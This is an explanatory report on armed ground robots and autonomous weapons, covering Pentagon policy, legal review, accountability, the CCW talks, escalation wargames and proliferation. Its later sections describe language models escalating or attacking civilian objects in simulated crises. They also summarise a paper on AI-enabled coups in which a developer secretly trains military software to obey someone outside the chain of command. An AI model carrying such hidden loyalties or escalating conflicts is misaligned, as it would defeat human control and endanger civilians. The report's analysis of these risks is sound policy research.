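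Under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027, and the command is to be able to start operating by 1 October. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress does not pass the legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, so part of the work could begin without it.

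The new combatant command's mission statement is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. Combatant commands have to follow the Directive, so this one would need the same approvals as the others, and its commander could not request a waiver directly. But Hegseth wants it to have powers like those of a military service, probably including the power to buy weapons. Because its purpose would be to field robots quickly, the command would have a reason to classify a borderline robot as semi-autonomous.

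### Legal review of new weapons

Most countries have no equivalent of the Directive, but many are bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. It requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but the Directive requires a legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

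Legal reviewers generally ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. A ground robot's machine gun passes easily, since armies have used such guns for more than a century. Software that selects targets is harder to review because its error rate depends on the surroundings. Reviewers need test results from places like those where the robot will fight, and a software update can make those results obsolete.

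Each government reviews the legality of its own weapons and does not have to publish the outcome. Only a minority of states are known to carry out such reviews regularly. A weapon that passes can still be used unlawfully, so the review cannot replace a judgement about each attack.

National policies differ less than their wording suggests. Britain's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sounds stricter than the American position because it promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, though, setting a weapon's limits in advance can sometimes be enough.

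China told the CCW in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its definition covered only lethal weapons that work without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped, kill regardless of circumstances and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A robot that chose its own human targets would fall outside that definition if a person could stop it.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing

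Suppose an armed robot shoots a boy who is carrying his father's rifle home. If an operator aimed and fired the gun, the same law applies to the operator as to any other soldier. Deliberately attacking a civilian is a war crime, and some courts have held that recklessly attacking one is too. An honest and reasonable mistake usually isn't a war crime, so many wrongful deaths in war lead to no conviction even when a human made every decision.

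An operator who approved the software's suggestion formally made the decision, but he may have had only two seconds to look at a picture with a red box already drawn around a boy. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because he takes the blame for a system he barely controlled.

If the software chose the boy, prosecutors would turn to the commander. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. But a robot cannot have criminal intent, so there may be no subordinate's crime to prevent or punish. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander was personally at fault, for example by sending the robot into a crowded street knowing that it confused civilians with fighters. The case of the quadcopters reportedly sent towards Bakhmut with orders to destroy everything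 would be much easier to prosecute. Just Security's example of the scattered tank formation would be harder, because the commander approved a specific target.

Developers are further still from the event. They may have finished their work years earlier, and their software may have passed every test the military set. In the United States, the government contractor defence often protects a company that followed the military's specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew about. It would not protect a company that concealed a known fault.

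The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine fired the weapon. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict liable for compensation when it breaks the rules. Victims still struggle to collect it, because courts generally do not let them sue a foreign government for its conduct in war. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. No one was convicted, but in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

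In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument for an accountability gap. He argued that the more a machine's choices are its own, the less fair it is to blame its programmer or commander, and that it makes no sense to punish a machine. He concluded that using the weapon is wrong if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Human Rights Watch (2023) says the Directive does not adequately address concerns about accountability.

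The usual reply is that somebody always decides to deploy the weapon. The defence official quoted by NOTUS put responsibility on "the human operator and the chain of command", and several military lawyers argue the same. This argument is strong when a commander ignored a warning. It is much weaker when everyone acted reasonably and the software failed in a way no test had revealed, because calling a commander responsible does not prove that he did anything wrong.

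Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, offers a better answer in *War Torts* (2016). She proposes that states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no individual is proven guilty, much as companies pay for accidents in dangerous industries. That would compensate the boy's family and give the army a reason to buy safer robots. It would not satisfy people who think a wrongful killing should be punished, and states would have to agree to it.

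The responsibility gap looks real for criminal guilt but smaller than Sparrow suggests, because ordinary soldiers' mistakes often go unpunished too. It could also grow if evidence is lost. Investigators would need the robot's video, its software version and a record of who approved what. The Directive calls for technology that personnel can audit, but if a robot loses its link and then burns, the only copy of this evidence may be destroyed.

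### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners want to avoid the problem by requiring meaningful human control over every use of force. The phrase has no agreed definition, but most versions require that a person has enough information to judge the target, enough time to think, and the power to stop the attack, and that the weapon behaves predictably within a limited area and period. The crew near Kharkiv who read the cardboard sign met all of these conditions. A person supervising five robots with self-firing turrets might have a stop button for each but not enough time to think before they fire.

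The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more precisely in 2018. They require the system to respond to the reasons people have for using or withholding force, and its behaviour to be traceable to somebody who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. A gun that kept firing at a man after he dropped his rifle would fail the first condition even if a supervisor was watching. The definition does not require a person to pull the trigger, so it demands less of the operator but more of the machine.

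The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who sent a robot to clear one building for an hour might meet this standard. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances. The right level does vary, but the vagueness also makes the standard very hard to fail.

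### The CCW talks in Geneva

Diplomats have argued over these phrases for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2025 they were working with a compromise, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". SIPRI reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Under that wording, the rules might not cover a robot that selects people and fires rubber bullets at them.

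The draft discussed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) became weaker in September 2026, when it lost a requirement for a human to check the target before a strike, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Two months later, the convention's 128 member states met to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

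Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last night of the conference. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol", and by two in the morning the commitment was only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to a single word, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold favours a treaty and is scathing about the result, but the sequence of drafts is detailed enough to be useful to readers who don't share that view.

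The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate. A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is legally binding. Jurist sets out the main positions:

- The United States wanted voluntary norms.
- Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.
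- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one.
- The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". It is at least the first time the group has had a deadline for writing an instrument. But the same consensus rule will apply to the draft, so Russia or the United States can veto binding rules again in 2028.

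Treaty supporters could negotiate in another forum, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. One option is the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. The United States has become more hostile there too. It voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one the next time, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A treaty without the main military powers would not bind the armies most likely to build these robots, though it might make the weapons harder to sell. It also wouldn't restrict most of today's armed ground robots, because their operators choose the targets.

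### Limits set by companies

Some manufacturers have set their own limits. In 2022, six companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. The pledge carries no penalty, and it did not prevent the Marines from testing a rocket launcher on a robot reportedly made by Unitree, one of the six. Ghost Robotics, whose four-legged robots have carried rifles, did not sign it. Companies that keep such a pledge will not design gun mounts, but a buyer with a workshop can still add one.

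AI companies can make such limits harder to ignore because they can write them into a licence and may keep running the software themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) described the rejection as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

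Anthropic's refusal was narrower than the publicity suggested. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, it was to last until the models could ensure that autonomous weapons would not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. The military was already using Claude to assess intelligence and plan strikes. The dispute had little direct bearing on robots with guns, since large models are too slow to control a turret, but it could matter more for software that plans a robot's mission or proposes its targets.

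The June order seems designed to prevent a repeat. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that soldiers depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets these requirements as aimed at suppliers that want to limit how the government uses their products.

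The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments should decide which lawful weapons to use, and that a supplier should not be able to switch off a tool during a battle. But the developer may know better than anyone where its model fails, and under this policy it could lose the contract for warning that the model is unreliable. One company's refusal is also a weak safeguard if a competitor is willing to take its place.

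### Police robots in Dallas and San Francisco

The Directive does not apply to American police forces, which own many of the same bomb-disposal robots as the military. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After negotiations failed, police killed him with an explosive charge carried by a remotely controlled robot. It was widely reported as the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone. Because people had made every decision, it was clear whose conduct a grand jury should examine, and it later declined to indict the officers involved.

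American police also need a stronger justification for deadly force than soldiers do, because they may use it only against someone who poses a serious threat. Sending a robot can weaken that justification, because an officer at a safe distance cannot claim to be in danger from a man in a locked room. In Dallas, the police argued that any other approach would have exposed officers to grave danger. Police can also use tear gas, which a treaty bans in war but not in law enforcement.

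San Francisco debated in advance whether police could kill with robots, because a California law requires local approval of the military equipment that police use. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to allow this when lives were at imminent risk and other options were inadequate. Only a few senior officers could have authorised it. The police department said it had no plans to fit guns to robots but might use a robot to carry explosives. After a week of protests the board banned the practice for the time being and sent the policy back to a committee. Police could still use the robots to dispose of bombs and look into dangerous rooms.

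## Escalation and the decision to use force

Armed robots could start or widen a war in three main ways. Leaders may use force more readily when none of their own soldiers are at risk, machines may act faster than governments can signal to each other, and one side may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. Most of the evidence comes from wargames about aircraft. Kallenborn (2026), in *Towards Robot Armies?*, found no earlier study focused on what ground robots mean for the United States beyond the battlefield.

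### Starting a fight when no soldiers are at risk

Theories of why states usually settle their disputes assume that states suffer losses in war. Gartzke, in *Blood and Robots*, points out that this assumption weakens when few lives are lost in the fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 points. State A thinks it has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war, while state B puts A's chance at 45%. Each expects its own losses in a war to equal 10 points. A will accept any settlement worth at least 50 points (60 − 10), and B will concede up to 55 (45 + 10), so they can reach a deal. If robots cut A's expected losses to 2 points, A wants at least 58 and no deal is possible. If the two states agreed about the odds, A's lower losses would narrow the range of possible settlements but not eliminate it.

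Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) expect autonomous weapons to replace soldiers in many battlefield roles. A government attacking a weaker country would then face less opposition at home. They also expect equally strong countries to have more small conflicts, any of which could escalate.

This argument depends on robots saving more lives than today's ground robots do. Ukrainian crews work within a few kilometres of the enemy, so a government that sent such robots into another country would have to send people too. If destroying the robots does little to hurt the attacker, the defender also has more reason to strike the crews, the factories that build the robots or even cities.

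Layton, in *Our New Model Robot Armies*, expects robots to favour the defender, which would make invasions less attractive. Ukraine's experience loosely fits this, since one gun robot helped hold a crossroads for 45 days, while 28 robots failed to take a position near Lyman. But a state could seize lightly guarded land by surprise and leave robots to defend it. In a NATO exercise in Latvia in May 2026, wheeled robots surprised troops who had only aerial drones, according to the commander of the side with the robots (C4ISRNET, *Near Russian border NATO grapples with ground robots in combat*, 2026).

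### Machine speed and RAND's wargame

In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020), defence researcher Burgess Laird explains how fast weapons could make a crisis between the United States and Russia harder to control. A government that fears a sudden attack by autonomous weapons may strike first. Once fighting starts, the weapons may move faster than leaders can exchange messages or consider a diplomatic way out. If one side slows its attacks to show it is willing to talk, the other side's software may treat the lull as a chance to advance.

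Laird is most concerned about nuclear forces. Autonomous swarms might attack Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad as part of an ordinary military campaign. Because Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, Moscow could think the United States was trying to disarm it, and might use its nuclear weapons while it still could.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame used to explore the effects of machine speed. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. All sides had AI and autonomous systems, and players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their machines. The machines' speed led to unintended escalation.

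In the game, the conflict escalated until people died, though the researchers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature."

The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an attack better than uncrewed ones. Soldiers stationed in an allied country deter partly because an attacker would have to kill them, and their government could hardly ignore their deaths. Yet the researchers also found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Perhaps allies judge commitment by the total size of the force, while attackers care more about whom they would have to kill.

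RAND calls the work exploratory. A single game can show that machines might escalate a crisis in ways people don't expect, but not how likely this is or whether the same players would have escalated with crewed forces.

Ground robots approach slowly, which gives governments time to talk, but their guns can fire within seconds. In May 2020, shots from North Korea hit a South Korean guard post in the Demilitarized Zone. South Korea took about half an hour to return fire, partly because a remotely controlled machine gun failed, and the exchange went no further. If both sides had used automatic guns, the guns could have fired at each other before any officer had time to make a call.

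### When a malfunction looks like an attack

The UN Command investigated the 2020 shooting but could not determine whether North Korea had fired on purpose. Intent would be harder to establish if a robot fired, because observers across the border could not tell whether an operator had ordered the shot, the software had failed or somebody had hacked the robot.

How the other side interprets a robot's shot depends heavily on the political situation. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake each day. In quiet times, the chance that its owner orders an attack might be only 1 in 100,000 a day, so a shot would almost certainly be an accident. In a crisis, the chance of an ordered attack might rise to 1 in 100 a day, and a shot would then be about ten times as likely to be deliberate as accidental. A government could reasonably assume it was under attack, but if it retaliated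 every time, about one in eleven retaliations would be for a malfunction.

Automated weapons have already made fatal identification errors. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. Britain was an ally and accepted that the attack on its jet was a mistake. A rival government would have had much less reason to believe that, especially since a country that had attacked on purpose could also blame its software.

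Countries could reduce this danger by keeping armed robots away from disputed borders, warning each other about exercises and agreeing on how to report accidents. They could also keep records for outside investigators to check, though few armies would want a rival to inspect their targeting software. NSCAI, an American government commission on AI, warned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation. It opposed a global ban but said countries must act to reduce the risk.

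### Losing a drone instead of a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two cases also differed in other ways, so *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) studied how militaries respond to losing an aircraft by using games in which only the type of aircraft changed.

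He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as an American military planning staff after the fictional country of Katunia shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally. Four teams lost a Predator drone, while the other three lost a crewed MC-12 and the four people aboard. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

| What the team did | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
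|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended a military recovery operation | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Expressed a desire to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

One drone team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator", while an Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." The drone teams still wanted to respond, and suggested diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force.

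Of the seven teams, only the three that lost a crew recommended strikes. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance of three strike recommendations all coming from those teams would be 1 in 35. The difference is therefore unlikely to be luck, but seven teams are too few to measure its size. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued, so deaths are only part of the explanation.

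The players were all American, faced only one shootdown, and had no opposing team to react to their plans. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation, so restraint after one loss could encourage another attack.

### Why the wargames point in different directions

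Both studies found that human deaths made players more aggressive, although RAND's players lost control of escalation and Lin-Greenberg's drone teams held back. The studies differed more in how much time people had to decide than in how they responded to deaths. RAND's machines could act before their owners had decided what to do, whereas Lin-Greenberg's drone was remotely piloted and the teams had half an hour to discuss its loss.

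His results therefore apply best to today's teleoperated robots, while RAND's warning applies to robots that can fire by themselves. An army that automated its guns might lose the restraint he found. Its leaders would still care little about a destroyed robot, but the robot beside it could return fire before they could decide not to retaliate.

Lin-Greenberg also argues that drones lead states to use force more often while limiting how far each crisis grows. Which effect matters more depends on how much more often states use force and how much less likely each use is to escalate, and nobody has good estimates of either. Suppose a government sends crewed patrols into disputed territory ten times, with a 2% chance each time of starting a wider fight. The total risk is about 18%. If it sends robots 60 times with a 0.5% chance each time, the total risk rises to about 26%, even though each patrol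 is only a quarter as likely to start a wider fight.

In a later book, quoted in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". These extra options short of war let leaders respond mildly to an incident, but also give them more ways to start one.

### How far the results apply on the ground

A shootdown is over in seconds, but a ground robot can stay where it is and control a road or a public square. Lin-Greenberg asked players how they would respond to losing a machine. But if armed robots entered a town, its government would have to decide whether to accept an occupation, and might use force to remove them even if nobody had died. Wavell Room, a British military website, describes air power as arguably a smaller political commitment than ground troops. Robots holding a town would probably look more like an invasion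 than an air patrol does.

Ground robots also work closer to people than aircraft do. Killing the crew that charges a robot's batteries could provoke the same anger as killing a pilot, and a robot that shot residents could provoke the same anger on the other side. These differences make escalation more likely than the aircraft games suggest.

Governments may care even less about losing a ground robot than about losing a drone. Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. That drone cost as much as about 11,000 Ukrainian ground robots at their average marketplace price.

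The most relevant ground wargame tested tactics rather than behavior in a crisis. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to simulate company-sized battles between American and Russian forces. Players on both sides used robotic combat vehicles as armed scouts and often as bait. The remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that opponents could easily exploit.

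Using robots as bait makes sense in a war, because an enemy who shoots at one reveals where his guns are. In a border crisis, the same tactic could lead to the first shots. The defender may not know whether an approaching robot is bait or the start of an assault, and the side that sent it may have wanted him to fire.

Nobody appears to have repeated Lin-Greenberg's comparison using a ground robot and a crewed vehicle. This would be fairly simple, and one version could have the robot occupy a village instead of driving past it. Including players from the village's own country would be at least as important as including players from the country that sent the robot.

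### AI advice in a crisis

AI could also influence the officials who decide whether to retaliate. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. That makes the models a poor substitute for experts, although it does not show which group made better decisions. The models tested are now several generations old.

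In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes AI escalation. A model might choose to attack because of its training, the way researchers describe the crisis, or a lack of peaceful options in the game. Until researchers can separate these causes, a model that behaves cautiously in one wargame may not do so in another. The same uncertainty applies to Drinkall's 2025 simulations, in which language models attacked civilian objects.

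None of these studies put a model in charge of a ground robot. They are still relevant to robots because advice from a model that favours escalation could make leaders more willing to use a force they already regard as low-risk.

### Spread to weaker states and armed groups

Jeffers (2015) warned in a US Army paper that cheap and widely available robots would help both states and armed groups challenge American power on land. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expected autonomous weapons to spread easily and cause an arms race. Ukraine has since shown that a country with far less money than the United States can build ground robots in large numbers. It built them to resist an invasion, so their spread can help defenders as well as aggressors.

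Armed groups adopted small aerial drones quickly. Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016–17. Ground robots are less attractive to such groups because the robots depend on workshops and friendly drones overhead. A group could probably use a few robots for isolated attacks long before it could hold a street with them.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard the spread of autonomous weapons as inevitable. Their claim is more convincing for the spread of parts than for the spread of effective robot forces. Governments can't realistically restrict every motor, camera and battery, because farm machines and delivery robots use them too. They can more easily control complete gun turrets, military radios and guns, which export laws often cover already.

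Targeting software is harder to control because it costs almost nothing to copy and a government cannot recall it after a leak. States that export armed robots could check who will use them, limit access to updates and keep records that help trace captured machines. Ukraine and Russia will also need to account for large stocks of robots when the war ends, as states have had to secure surplus rifles and missiles after earlier wars.

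Robots built from commercial parts could make escalation more likely too. A government attacked by robots cannot capture and question soldiers, so it may blame the wrong country. A state could also use an armed group's robots to hide its own role.

### Robots that cannot refuse an order

Leaders have always needed other people to use force for them, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Refusal does not always prevent the use of force. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters, but the Chinese government found other commanders and later imprisoned him.

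Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that autonomous military robots could remove this check. The paper concerns machines far more capable than today's, able to replace soldiers completely. Ground robots would be especially useful in a coup because plotters need to hold the parliament and the streets around it. According to Forethought, a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could stop other forces from intervening, so plotters would not need to automate the whole army.

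Forethought describes four ways to gain control of such a force:

- A military builds robots that put one leader's orders above the law.
- A developer secretly trains the software to obey somebody outside the chain of command.
- An attacker hacks robots that are already in service.
- A small group uses advanced AI to build its own robot force in secret.

In one of its scenarios, the robots have to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has made clear which comes first if the two conflict.

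Current robots are a long way from letting a small group carry out a coup. A coup that needed 500 teleoperated robots would need about 500 operators, as well as mechanics and battery crews, and many of them could refuse. If one person could supervise 50 robots, ten operators would be enough. Reducing the number of operators is sensible on a supply route, but with armed robots it also reduces the number of people who could refuse to take part.

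Armies would presumably test their robots for hidden loyalties and unsafe command rules. Forethought expects them to be careful, but thinks an arms race or a crisis could rush deployment. If one company were far ahead of the others, outside inspectors might also lack the skill to find what it had hidden.

A more hopeful objection is that robots could refuse unlawful orders more reliably than soldiers, who often obey them. A designer could make robots refuse to fire on a parliament or a peaceful crowd. Forethought wants military AI to follow the law, but recognises that the law may be unclear in a constitutional crisis, when rival authorities each claim to be legitimate. A leader could also use AI to write a plausible legal excuse for an unlawful order.

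A robot that can reject a commander's order is partly outside that commander's control, which conflicts somewhat with meaningful human control. The conflict is smaller if the robot can refuse only by holding its fire. It then cannot take power for itself or anyone else, although a mistaken refusal in battle could still get soldiers killed.

Forethought's proposed safeguards include buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also proposes having independent experts search for secret loyalties, and security strong enough to stop a developer's own executives from adding them. Using several suppliers would help against a hacker or a disloyal company, but it would do little if every supplier had followed the same instruction to put the president's orders first.

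A leader could also remove many of these protections before seizing power. Forethought accepts this but argues that removing some of them would require other people's consent, and that leaders may be less tempted if a coup never looks easy. Its later *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that legislatures often lack the access and expertise to supervise government AI. Companies cannot easily supervise it either, because their contracts may forbid them to keep any data. The June 2026 White House order would further limit companies' role by preventing suppliers from disabling AI that soldiers depend on.

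For now, the simplest safeguard is to give each armed robot its own operator and divide the operators among several commands. This is imperfect, because an operator 10 km away may find it easier to obey orders than a soldier facing the crowd would, and a commander may be able to control what the operator sees on the screen.
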